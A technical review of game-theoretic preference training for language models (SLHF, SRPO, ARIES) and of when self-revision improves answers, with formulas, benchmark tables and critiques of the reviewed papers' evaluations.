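- A losing newcomer can't spoil the result for an answer that would have won without it and that beats it head to head.

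They prove that for three alternatives, minimax is the only rule, apart from how it breaks ties, that has these properties and meets some basic conditions, such as treating all voters equally.

The main fault of minimax is that it can pick an answer that loses to every other answer. Suppose three equal groups rank A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. In each group, 45% of people rank a fourth answer, D, first and 55% rank it last. D then loses to each of the others by 55 to 45. But A, B and C each lose to one of the other two by 67 to 33, so D's worst loss is the smallest and the drafter writes D.

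Both older methods avoid D here. The Nash policy mixes A, B and C equally, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair scores D lowest. The SLHF reviser would replace D with one of the others, but that gives it no advantage over a single reward score in this example.

Darlington (2018) argues in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* that such cases come from artificial examples and that elections can safely ignore them. Minimax picked the best winners in his simulations. The Condorcet Internet Voting Service, which has run more than 13,000 polls, made minimax its default in 2017 after the service's founder read an earlier version of the paper.

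Minimax's flaws may be harder to ignore for a language model than for an election, because an election has a handful of candidates while a prompt has a huge number of possible answers, many of them near-copies. A, B and C could be three wordings of the same answer, since every voter ranks D either above all three or below all three. If A were the only wording, it would beat D by 55 to 45 and the drafter would write it. Adding B and C makes D win. *Split Cycle* (2020) lists this sensitivity to "clones" among minimax's failures, along with the possibility of picking an answer that loses every comparison. The clone problem arises only if the near-copies beat one another in a cycle, by wider margins than they beat D. It's unknown whether people's preferences form such cycles, but an erratic judge's might.

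Switching to another voting rule would mean giving up something else. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) proves that no rule can always pick a Condorcet winner (an answer that beats every other head to head) when there is one, never pick an answer that loses to every other, never make an answer lose because it gained a supporter who ranks it first, and also settle ties in a reasonable way. An earlier result, *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024), also had to assume that the rule uses only the order of the margins, not their exact size.

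### Training with StackelbergGDA

The closed-form solutions require sums over every possible answer, which can't be computed for text. Pásztor and colleagues approximate the solutions with an algorithm called StackelbergGDA, where GDA stands for gradient descent–ascent. In its ideal form, the algorithm stores a probability for every answer to every prompt. It repeatedly adjusts the drafter's probabilities by a small step to increase the objective and the reviser's by a larger step to decrease it.

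In the practical version, one network plays both roles. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample one draft for each.
2. Add each draft to the conversation, ask the same network to improve it, and sample one revision.
3. Ask the preference model how likely the draft is to beat the revision.
4. Update the network so that drafts and revisions that did well become more likely.

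The size of each update follows from the objective. The log-probability of the draft gets the weight

$$p(y\succ y'\mid x)+\beta_R\log\frac{\omega(y'\mid x,y)}{\omega_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)}-\beta_D\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the log-probability of the revision gets the weight

$$\kappa\,\Big(p(y'\succ y\mid x)-\beta_R\log\frac{\omega(y'\mid x,y)}{\omega_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)}\Big)$$

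where $\kappa$ sets how much faster the reviser learns. Trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average weight, from each of these. Otherwise most sampled texts would become more likely, and only the differences between them would carry information.

The objective implies these weights, and they match the gradients in Formenti and colleagues. The loss that Pásztor and colleagues print differs in its penalty terms. It uses the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm, and the reviser's penalty has the wrong sign, so that penalty would reward moving away from the reference model. This may be an error in the write-up and not in their code.

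The method needs fairly little compute and memory. It uses two samples per prompt, the same as most NLHF methods. It doesn't have to sample from a mixture of policies, as Nash-MD-PG, the NLHF algorithm that Pásztor and colleagues use for comparison, does. It also doesn't need the extra network that PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, keeps in memory to estimate future reward.

The reviser has to learn faster than the drafter because the drafter's reward is only right when the reviser replies well. Suppose the reviser in the example is untrained and writes A, B and C equally often. Against this reviser, A wins 53% of the time, B 55% and C 42%, so training would push the drafter towards B, which a Bradley–Terry fit also ranks first. A becomes the best draft only after the reviser has learned to answer B with A.

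In the ideal version, the reviser can learn at its own speed because it has its own probabilities. In the practical version, the reviser and drafter share a network, so every update to the reviser also changes the drafter. Multiplying the reviser's part of the loss by $\kappa$, which was 5 in the main experiments, gives the reviser more influence on the shared weights but doesn't really give it a separate learning rate.

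### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Pásztor and colleagues guarantee convergence only for the ideal version of StackelbergGDA, and only for the average of all the policies it produces during training. The number of steps needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error, so halving the error takes about four times as many steps.

Guaranteeing only that the average policy converges is weak, because two players can circle an equilibrium without getting closer to it while the average of their positions still approaches it. Developers deploy the network from the end of training, and averaging the output probabilities of thousands of past networks would be impractical. Pásztor and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm, perhaps one based on mirror descent, could guarantee that the final policies converge.

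Formenti and colleagues answered this in October 2026 with Stackelberg Mirror Descent–Ascent (SMIDA). They designed it for a different game, in which the players' score is the disagreement among several preference models. But their proof works for any fixed score, and using $p(y'\succ y\mid x)$ as the score gives SLHF. Each step updates the reviser by

$$\omega_{t+1}(y'\mid x,y)\;\propto\;\omega_t(y'\mid x,y)^{\,1-\eta_R\beta_R}\;\omega_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)^{\,\eta_R\beta_R}\;\exp\big(\eta_R\,p(y'\succ y\mid x)\big)$$

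where $\eta_R$ is the reviser's step size. The first two factors blend the current reviser with its reference model, and the exponential then shifts probability towards revisions that beat the draft. The drafter's update has the same form, with step size $\eta_D$ and with the draft's value against the current reviser in place of the win probability.

The theorem requires both penalties to be positive, both reference models to give every answer some chance, and the step sizes to satisfy

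$$0<\eta_D\beta_D<\eta_R\beta_R\le 1$$

After $t$ steps, the KL divergence between each player's policy and its equilibrium policy is then at most a constant times $(1-\eta\beta)^t$, where $\eta$ and $\beta$ are that player's own. If $\eta\beta$ is 0.1, this bound falls tenfold every 22 steps.

The proof relies on the reviser's closed form, which shows that the best reply to a draft doesn't change as the drafter learns. The reviser therefore has a fixed target. Apart from a normalising constant, each update multiplies the gap between the reviser's log-probabilities and the target's by $1-\eta_R\beta_R$. Formenti and colleagues show that the error in the drafter's reward is exactly $\beta_R$ times the KL divergence between the current reviser and the ideal one. This error shrinks faster than the drafter learns, so it can't keep the drafter from reaching its own target.

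If $\eta_R\beta_R=1$, the reviser reaches its target in a single step, which shows how much easier the ideal problem is than the real one. Someone who could list all the answers and knew every preference between them could write down the solution. The theorem settles the question that Pásztor and colleagues raised, but it guarantees nothing about a neural network, where changing the probability of one answer changes many others.

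For language models, Formenti and colleagues use a policy-gradient version without this guarantee. They train two separate networks, sampling four drafts per prompt and four revisions per draft. They start the reviser's learning rate equal to the drafter's and gradually raise it to 2.5 times the drafter's. Training was often unstable when they started at the final ratio.

### The same game as supervised learning

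Choi and colleagues had formulated nearly the same game in 2024, in self-improving robust preference optimization (SRPO). Their objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[p(y'\succ y\mid x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Replacing $p(y'\succ y\mid x)$ with $1-p(y\succ y'\mid x)$ turns this into the SLHF objective with $\beta_R=\beta_D=\beta$. Pásztor and colleagues allow the two penalties to differ, but the methods differ more in how they train. StackelbergGDA generates new drafts and revisions and uses a preference model to compare them, while SRPO learns from a fixed set of pairs that people have compared. Pásztor and colleagues don't cite SRPO or test against it.

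SRPO's derivation turns the closed-form solutions around. Instead of using known preferences to calculate the best policies, it asks what the policies' probabilities must be to match the votes. Write $R(y'\mid y)$ for the log of how much more likely the reviser is than its reference model to turn $y$ into $y'$, and $D(y)$ for the same quantity for the drafter writing $y$:

$$R(y'\mid y)=\log\frac{\omega(y'\mid x,y)}{\omega_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)},\qquad D(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

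Taking logs of the reviser's solution gives $p(y'\succ y\mid x)=\beta R(y'\mid y)+\beta\log Z(x,y)$. The obstacle is $Z$, the sum over all possible revisions. But the formula also holds when the revision is a copy of the draft, and a copy wins exactly half the time. Subtracting that case removes $Z$:

$$p(y'\succ y\mid x)=\tfrac12+\beta\big[R(y'\mid y)-R(y\mid y)\big]$$

So the chance that $y'$ beats $y$ fixes how much the ideal reviser favours switching to $y'$ over repeating $y$.

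The drafter comes in through the same sum. With equal penalties, its solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/Z(x,y)$, so $\log Z(x,y)$ equals $-D(y)$ plus a constant for the prompt. Choi and colleagues substitute this, write the formula for both orders of the pair, and subtract to remove the constant:

$$p(y'\succ y\mid x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[R(y'\mid y)-R(y\mid y')+D(y')-D(y)\big]$$

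The paper's version of this identity has the signs of the two drafter terms reversed, but the training loss that follows it has the correct signs.

Each identity then becomes a squared error on pairs of a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. The reviser's loss is

$$\Big(\tfrac12-\beta\big[R(y_w\mid y_l)-R(y_l\mid y_l)\big]\Big)^2+\Big(\tfrac12-\beta\big[R(y_w\mid y_w)-R(y_l\mid y_w)\big]\Big)^2$$

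The first part teaches the reviser that, given the losing answer, it should switch to the winner. The second teaches it that, given the winning answer, it should leave it alone. The joint loss trains both roles:

$$\Big(1-\beta\big[R(y_w\mid y_l)-R(y_l\mid y_w)+D(y_w)-D(y_l)\big]\Big)^2$$

SRPO minimises a weighted average of the two.

At the penalty of 0.01 that Choi and colleagues used for summaries, the reviser's loss sets a target gap of 50 between the two log-ratios. At that gap, the reviser favours the winner over the loser $e^{50}$ times as strongly as the reference model does. Over a summary of 50 tokens (the word pieces that a model writes one at a time), that is a factor of only about 2.7 per token. The target is smaller when people disagree. If 70% of voters choose one answer, the squared error is lowest at a gap of 20.

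Choi and colleagues state that any weighting of the two losses, including using either one alone, recovers the solution of the game. This seems too strong. The reviser's loss alone doesn't train the drafter. The joint loss alone can reach zero even if the drafter stays the same as its reference model, as long as the reviser repeats most drafts and has the right odds for the rest. Using both losses determines the reviser first and then the drafter.

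The derivation resembles that of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Unlike DPO's formula, which holds only if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, SRPO's holds for any preference function, including one with cycles.

SRPO's ideal solution also doesn't depend on which answers the dataset contains most often. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, F, G and H. H beats F 70% of the time and G 75% of the time, and F beats G 99% of the time. When the dataset samples all three equally, DPO and SRPO both favour H. When 70% of the sampled answers are G, DPO favours F, because F is mostly compared with G and almost always beats it. SRPO still favours H, but only slightly. With their penalty of 1, the exact solution produces H 39% of the time, F 36% and G 26%.

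This independence needs enough votes on every pair, and with real text almost all pairs are missing from the data.

The example also shows that a reviser's best reply to a draft may not be the best answer. H beats both F and G, but an ideal reviser without a penalty would revise G into F, because F beats G 99% of the time and H beats it only 75% of the time. A second revision would then turn F into H.

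A reviser trained on fixed pairs learns from drafts in the dataset, but after training it has to revise its own model's drafts, which may have different faults. The advantage of fixed pairs is that the votes can come straight from people, so there is no preference model in the training loop for the reviser to exploit. StackelbergGDA trains the reviser on current drafts instead, but it needs a preference model to judge every pair.

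### Stackelberg methods without a reviser

A method called "Stackelberg" doesn't necessarily train a reviser. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) surveys several methods with a leader and a follower. In STA-RLHF (2024), the language model leads and the reward model follows, so the reward model adapts as the language model changes. SPAC (2024) uses the same structure for training on fixed data, but updates both players at the same speed.

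Stackelberg game preference optimization (SGPO), which Chu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the easiest method to confuse with SLHF. In SGPO, the policy plays against a distribution of preferences, which shifts within a set limit to whatever is worst for the policy. The policy learns to do well even then, which is meant to help it cope with scarce or noisy preference data. Training produces a single policy and no reviser, because the preference distribution doesn't take drafts as input or generate answers.

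## Does one trained revision give preferred answers?

SLHF and SRPO both train a reviser to beat the draft, so the revision should usually win. A harder test is whether the draft and revision together do better than one answer from a model trained in the usual way, since revising roughly doubles the text the system has to write.

### SLHF on a small model

Pásztor and colleagues ran their main comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open chat model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters. They trained three systems from this model on HelpSteer2 prompts: SLHF, the Nash baseline Nash-MD-PG, and RLOO, a simple RLHF algorithm. They trained each system for 1,000 steps with 32 prompts per step, and tuned the learning rate and KL penalty for all three.

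The judge was the preference model used to train SLHF and the Nash baseline. It compares each pair of answers on five attributes and calculates the share that each answer wins. A win rate of 60% therefore means that an answer won on three of the five attributes on average, not that 60% of readers would choose it.

SLHF's revisions beat the Nash answers 59% of the time and their own drafts 60.5% of the time. The drafts tied with the Nash answers at 50%, but the two had different strengths. Compared with the starting model's answers, SLHF's drafts won on helpfulness 69% of the time and the Nash answers 65%, with similar gaps for correctness and coherence. The Nash answers did better on brevity and simplicity. Most users would probably prefer SLHF's balance of these qualities, although the reward models for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were the least accurate of the five.

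SLHF's revisions also beat the RLHF answers 66% of the time, but the RLHF baseline was weak. It maximised the average of the five rewards, and the rewards for short and simple answers were the easiest to raise. By the end of training, it mostly gave a stock apology. Its answers beat the starting model's on brevity 85% of the time but on helpfulness only 32% of the time, though the judge still preferred them overall 59% of the time. The Nash baseline did not develop this problem even though it had no reviser, so the 66% is not good evidence for revision.

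### Revising other models' drafts

Pásztor and colleagues then had every model revise every other model's drafts. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the revision, so a figure below 50% means the reviser made the draft worse.

| Reviser | Starting model's drafts | RLHF drafts | Nash drafts | SLHF drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 44% | 36% | 36% |
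| RLHF | 53% | 40% | 37% | 36% |
| Nash | 71% | 60% | 49% | 48% |
| SLHF | 80% | 67% | 60% | 61% |

Only the SLHF reviser improved the drafts of all four models. When the Nash model revised its own drafts, the revisions were preferred about as often as the drafts. This is some evidence that the SLHF reviser's gains don't come only from the extra computation of a second attempt, because the Nash model also wrote twice and didn't improve. But asking a model to revise may be a poor use of a second attempt if it was never trained to do so. Writing two independent answers and keeping the better one would be a stronger baseline.

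A reviser can also beat a weak draft without using it. The Nash model improved the starting model's drafts 71% of the time, but its fresh answers to the same prompts beat the starting model's answers 72% of the time, so seeing the draft didn't help.

For SLHF, the published results allow a more informative comparison, between revisions of its own drafts and revisions of the opponent's answers:

| Opponent | SLHF draft | SLHF revision of its own draft | SLHF revision of the opponent's answer |
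|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.4% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| RLHF | 61.3% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Nash | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.0% |

The last two columns are almost the same. If the reviser were exploiting preference cycles, it should do clearly better when it can see the answer it has to beat. The Nash row is the cleanest test because the judge rates Nash answers and SLHF drafts about equally, so neither gives the reviser a better starting point. Seeing the Nash answer added only 0.6 percentage points. The reviser trained only on its own drafts, which might make it worse at replying to other models. Still, the simplest explanation is that it writes answers of about the same quality whatever the draft, and rarely exploits a cycle.

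One likely reason the revisions beat the drafts is that the reviser's part of the loss counted five times as much as the drafter's, so the shared network may simply have learned to answer better when the prompt asks for an improvement. With equal weights, the reviser's lead over the drafter was about two points instead of eight, with both measured against the starting model. One way to check this would be to give the reviser an unrelated answer as its draft and see how much of the gain remains.

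### Larger models

SLHF's advantage over the Nash baseline disappears in larger models from the same family:

| Parameters | SLHF draft against Nash | SLHF revision against Nash | SLHF revision against its own draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

At the two larger model sizes, SLHF's draft and revision together only match a single NLHF answer. SLHF also trained for longer, with 2,000 steps against 1,500. The reviser outperforms NLHF only at the smallest size, although Pásztor and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms both RLHF and NLHF baselines".

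The reviser's win rate over its own drafts rose to 69% in these runs, but the drafts had fallen well behind the Nash answers, and worse drafts are easier to beat. This win rate is therefore a poor measure of how good the final answers are, since a developer could raise it by neglecting the drafter.

Pásztor and colleagues think that weighting the two roles differently would narrow the drafter's gap, though it might make the reviser worse. They also note that the 3-billion-parameter drafter was still improving when they stopped training. Either reweighting or longer training could help, but for now the evidence favours the Nash baseline at these model sizes, since it gets the same score while writing half as much.

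The judge may also be unreliable. It preferred the original 3-billion-parameter model to the original half-billion-parameter model only 49.6% of the time, even though larger models in a family usually give noticeably better answers. Its verdicts are therefore weak evidence of what people would prefer, whether SLHF won or lost.

### A second comparison with the Nash method

Formenti and colleagues compared SLHF with NLHF again in October 2026, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Both methods trained on the same 2,000 prompts for 63 steps, with two answers per prompt and the same preference model. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared their answers to 500 new prompts, judging each pair 11 times. It chose the SLHF draft 54.9% of the time.

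The researchers tested only the drafter, and each system wrote one answer, so the comparison used equal computation. It gives evidence about whether training against a reviser produces better drafts, but not about whether the reviser adds anything. In the earlier experiments at this size, the draft won only 38% of the time.

Several differences might explain the reversal. The new runs lasted 63 steps, instead of 2,000 for SLHF, and updated all of the network's weights, while the earlier ones trained only a small set of added weights. The preference model and the judge also differed. The drafter may do well early in training and fall behind later, but nobody can confirm that from two experiments that differ in so many ways.

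The lead is also small. With 500 prompts, the margin of error could be as much as 4 percentage points, and repeating the training might move the result further. A third policy in the same test did just as well, beating NLHF 54.9% of the time and SLHF's drafts 50.7% of the time. Formenti and colleagues had trained this policy to write answers on which several preference models agree, rather than to win comparisons. The NLHF run may have been weak. The test didn't include the untrained model, so we can't tell whether NLHF had improved on it.

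DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also not a fully independent judge. It labelled the data for the preference model used to train both methods, so both were trained indirectly on its preferences. That shouldn't favour one method over the other, but human judges may not prefer the method that wins with this judge.

### A general chat model

The largest SLHF experiment is a better test of whether a judge that had no part in training will prefer a revision. Pásztor and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that the Tülu 3 project had trained on example answers to follow instructions. During training, a 70-billion-parameter critic model from Skywork compared drafts with revisions. They tested the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, and on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions.

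| System | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before SLHF | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| SLHF draft | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| SLHF revision | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| Tülu 3 with DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

On AlpacaEval, the revision scores about 9 points higher than the draft with or without the length correction, so the gain doesn't come from writing more. It also can't come just from learning one judge's quirks, because the training judge was a different model from GPT-4, the AlpacaEval judge. The reviser may still have learned preferences that the two judges share.

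The comparison with DPO is harder to interpret. The DPO model started from the same Tülu 3 model and used the same prompts, but it learned from stronger models' answers and judgements. With the length correction, one SLHF draft scores slightly higher than one DPO answer, and the revision is 11 points ahead. Without the correction, DPO scores higher than both, which suggests that its answers are much longer. The correction accounts for GPT-4's tendency to favour long answers, so the corrected scores are probably the better guide.

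However, DPO wrote only one answer here, while SLHF wrote two to get its higher score. The published comparison also doesn't include a Nash or RLHF model trained with the same critic. It therefore shows that SLHF works at this size, but not that training a reviser works better than using the same critic to train a single policy.

### The loss of instruction-following

The clearest harm from revision in these experiments is on IFEval, where accuracy fell from 71.7% to 61.9%. A typical IFEval prompt asks for an answer of a certain length, with particular keywords or a set closing phrase. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement. The benchmark has 541 prompts, so about 53 more answers failed at least one requirement after revision than before.

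Even before SLHF training, the model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 59.9% when Pásztor and colleagues asked it to revise its answers. Training then raised accuracy by 4 points for drafts and 2 points for revisions, so the gap between them widened slightly.

They suggest that the longer prompt may be the cause, since the reviser has to read the draft as well as the request. Another possibility is that the last message, "Improve the previous answer!", draws attention away from the original instructions. A model that takes "improve" to mean "add something useful" could easily push an answer over a 100-word limit. The critic might then prefer the fuller answer, in which case training would do little to discourage the mistake.

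GPT-4 prefers the revisions on AlpacaEval, but an automated check finds that they break more instructions on another set of prompts. These results can both be true because most AlpacaEval prompts are ordinary questions without a checkable format. The draft is the safer answer for a request with strict requirements. Pásztor and colleagues expect that a reward for passing such checks could restore instruction-following, and propose combining it with the preference game.

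### SRPO on summaries

Choi and colleagues trained Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-7B on 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries that people had compared. SRPO needs no judge during training, so they used GPT-4 as the judge only in the final comparison with human-written summaries.

SRPO's revisions won more often than its drafts, both on Reddit posts and on XSum, a set of news articles the model hadn't been trained on. Revising didn't help DPO or IPO, a related method that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. SRPO's lead over them was larger on the news articles, where further revisions raised its win rate to as high as 90%.

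DPO and IPO produced as many versions as SRPO, but their flat results may reflect copying more than failed attempts at improvement. In the three examples that Choi and colleagues print, DPO's first revision is identical to its draft, and IPO changes at most the order of a few words. A better baseline would sample several summaries and choose among them.

One of the news examples also looks wrong. The article is about removing tributes from graves in Wales, but the DPO and IPO summaries both describe a politician's speeding case. Two separately trained models are unlikely to invent the same unrelated story, so someone probably matched their outputs to the wrong article. This matters only if it also happened in the scoring, in which case the baselines' results on news articles are too low.

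Length could also help explain the gains, because the scoring Choi and colleagues describe doesn't correct for it. The human summary of the graves article is one short sentence, and SRPO's draft is about as short. SRPO's revision adds the minister's reason for rejecting a new law. That detail is in the article and could well be useful, but a judge that scores detailed summaries higher would reward it even in a summary meant to be brief.

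Choi and colleagues also varied the weight on each of SRPO's two losses. Training on the reviser's loss alone nearly matched the best results, but training on the joint loss alone did not. Most of the benefit on summaries therefore came from learning to revise, and little came from teaching the drafter to anticipate the revision.

### SRPO on harder prompts

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues used SRPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers with preference labels from AI. They tested the trained model on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. After one revision, its answers beat those of Meta's chat version of the same model 56% of the time.

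SRPO's first answers roughly tied with those of the strongest baselines. They won 51% of comparisons with IPO and 54% with DPO, with a margin of error of about 4 points for 500 prompts. After every model had revised its answers once, SRPO won 57.5% against IPO and 67.5% against DPO.

Much of that jump probably comes from the opponents getting worse when they revised. All the models wrote twice, so the computation was equal, but only SRPO had trained for the second step. When Choi and colleagues measured every method against Meta's chat model instead, SRPO's lead over DPO and IPO grew from 4 points before revision to 6 points after it, a much smaller benefit than the rise from 54% to 67.5% suggests. Comparing SRPO's revision with DPO's first answer would be more useful, because a developer with a DPO model would not normally ask it to revise.

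### Revision without a game

*ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains from a trained reviser, using a simpler method. The method trains the drafter with DPO and the reviser with SRPO's reviser loss, using the same network for both. The drafter doesn't learn to anticipate the revision, so training isn't a game between the two.

The first comparison in the ARIES paper isolates the effect of training on revision fairly well. After training on 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs, ARIES and ordinary DPO gave first answers of similar quality, with length-corrected AlpacaEval scores of 19.1% and 17.9%. Three rounds of revision raised ARIES to 28.8% but DPO only to 18.3%. ARIES had also practised revising during its earlier supervised training, so the later preference training can't account for all of the difference.

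The model then generated its own training data. It answered new prompts and revised each answer three times. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored the four versions, and the highest and lowest scoring became a new training pair. Zeng and colleagues did this twice, with 5,000 and then 10,000 prompts. Their main baseline, iterative DPO, used the same reward model to choose among independent answers.

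| Method | AlpacaEval, first answer | AlpacaEval, after three revisions | Arena-Hard, first answer | Arena-Hard, after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIES | 45.0% | 62.3% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% | 23.7% |

The Skywork reward model influenced the training data, but the benchmarks' own language-model judges produced these scores. Both systems wrote four versions in the revised setting, although the baseline, as in the SRPO comparison, hadn't been trained to revise. A fairer comparison using the same computation would let the reward model pick the best of four independent DPO answers.

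The first answers may matter more in practice, because they don't need an extra revision step. ARIES's first answers scored 11 points higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval. Part of that lead came from training on revised answers. When Zeng and colleagues trained on independent samples instead, the score of the first answers fell from 45.0% to 40.7%, which was still well above the baseline. So a developer might use a reviser only during training, to produce better examples for the drafter.

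In ARIES, a scalar reward model chose the pairs in the last two rounds, so the preferences in them couldn't form cycles. Revision still added 17 points on AlpacaEval. A reviser trained with a Bradley–Terry version of the loss did about as well, scoring 66.2% on AlpacaEval and 49.9% on Arena-Hard after revision. These results support the claim that a trained reviser improves answers, but they also show that large gains are possible even when a single score can represent the preferences.

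### Preferred answers and correct answers

With revision, ARIES scored higher on AlpacaEval than GPT-4o, which had 57.5%, but an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have given better answers in general. AlpacaEval's rankings closely match human votes across ordinary chatbots, but that agreement may weaken for a model trained extensively to score well with a similar judge.

Math answers can be checked without relying on anyone's taste. For the final ARIES model, three revisions raised accuracy from 71.9% to 73.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 48.7% to 50.1% on the harder MATH benchmark. That is about 22 more correct answers out of 1,319 and 14 out of 1,024, so chance could explain much of the difference.

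Revision helped more when the first answers were poor. After the supervised stage of training, revision raised ARIES's score on MATH from 33% to 46%. But it also raised the score of an ordinary model with no revision training from 18% to 30%, so the extra attempt seems to account for most of this gain.

ARIES didn't train specifically on mathematics, and its revision prompt asks for clarity and concision as well as accuracy. A revision can succeed without correcting anything, and a clearer explanation can be worth having even if the final answer stays the same. The contrast with AlpacaEval therefore doesn't prove that the reviser was exploiting the judge. But the size of the preference gain is weak evidence of how many mistakes the reviser fixed.

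### Use in a commercial model

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses and lists SRPO among its training methods. The SRPO researchers work at Cohere, so this is not independent adoption, but it does show that the company found SRPO practical enough to use in training a large model.

SRPO didn't replace the single reward score at Cohere. Cohere also used DPO and IPO, and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model for reinforcement learning, evaluation and data filtering. In the last phase of training, it alternated between training on fixed preference pairs and reinforcement learning until human preference for the model stopped rising.

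Command A is also the only case here in which people judged the outcome. In the SLHF, SRPO and ARIES experiments, all the preference judgements came from language models or reward models. Cohere asked trained annotators to compare Command A's answers with those of rival models, without knowing which model wrote which, and to assess accuracy, instruction-following and style. But the rivals differed from Command A in size, data and almost every stage of training, so we can't tell from the results how much SRPO contributed or whether people prefer a revision to its draft.

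## When does revision at inference time help, and when does it stop?

The revisers in SLHF, SRPO and ARIES were trained to revise. An ordinary chatbot may have had no such training, yet users often ask for revisions. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% of the 159,134 requests in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, were for some kind of refinement.

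### Asking an untrained model to revise

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* traces the argument over whether revision at inference time works to two papers from 2023. Madaan and colleagues found that models could improve their answers using feedback they wrote themselves, a method called Self-Refine. Jie Huang and colleagues then found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Critics also pointed out that some of the reported gains depended on access to the correct answers. Both papers tested models that are now obsolete, so they are mostly of historical interest.

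*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five newer models in 2026. Revision helped most on Boolean satisfiability puzzles, where the task is to find true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%, and it almost never made a correct answer wrong.

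Revision helped much less on questions that are hard to check. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% had been right at first, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Across the BBEH tasks, revision helped most where answers were easy to verify. It tended to have no effect or do harm on tasks such as recommending a film, which is probably the closest of these tasks to a question of taste.

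RefineBench covers more open-ended work, including law and humanities essays. Each of its 1,000 problems has a checklist of about ten points, and GPT-4.1 checks which points an answer meets. The table gives the share of answers that met every point, first without revision and then after up to four revisions.

| Model | First answer | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
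| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

The feedback told the model which points it had missed, so the large gains in the last column are unsurprising. In a more informative test, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist without being told which points it had missed, and its score rose to 75.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix faults but struggle to find them.

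That is probably part of the explanation, but the checklist also gives the model information about the grader's standards. A good essay can reasonably leave out one of ten points, so these models could not have worked out those standards from the draft alone. Preference training may help a reviser in the same way, by teaching it what its judge rewards.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at finding faults in their own answers. But their first answers also tend to be better, which makes it harder for revision to help.

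### When a second pass pays off

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* separates the two effects of revision. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $h$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Revision therefore helps only if $a$ is below $r/(r+h)$. Two of the 29 open-weight models in the study show how much the starting point matters:

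| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 17% | 89% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 35% | 35% |
| Correct answers spoiled | 19% | 5% |
| Break-even starting accuracy | 65% | 87% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The larger model spoiled a much smaller share of its correct answers but still lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to correct. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and corrects 35% of its mistakes improves only if it spoils fewer than 2% of its correct answers.

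The smaller model's gain may also be weak evidence about revision. It started at 17%, which is very low for a model of this size (ARIES, which also has 8 billion parameters, started at 72%), so the second pass may have helped mainly by letting it write more while working out its answers.

Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. All five revision prompts compared on BoolQ lowered average accuracy across 11 models. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed the model to change its answer lowered it more.

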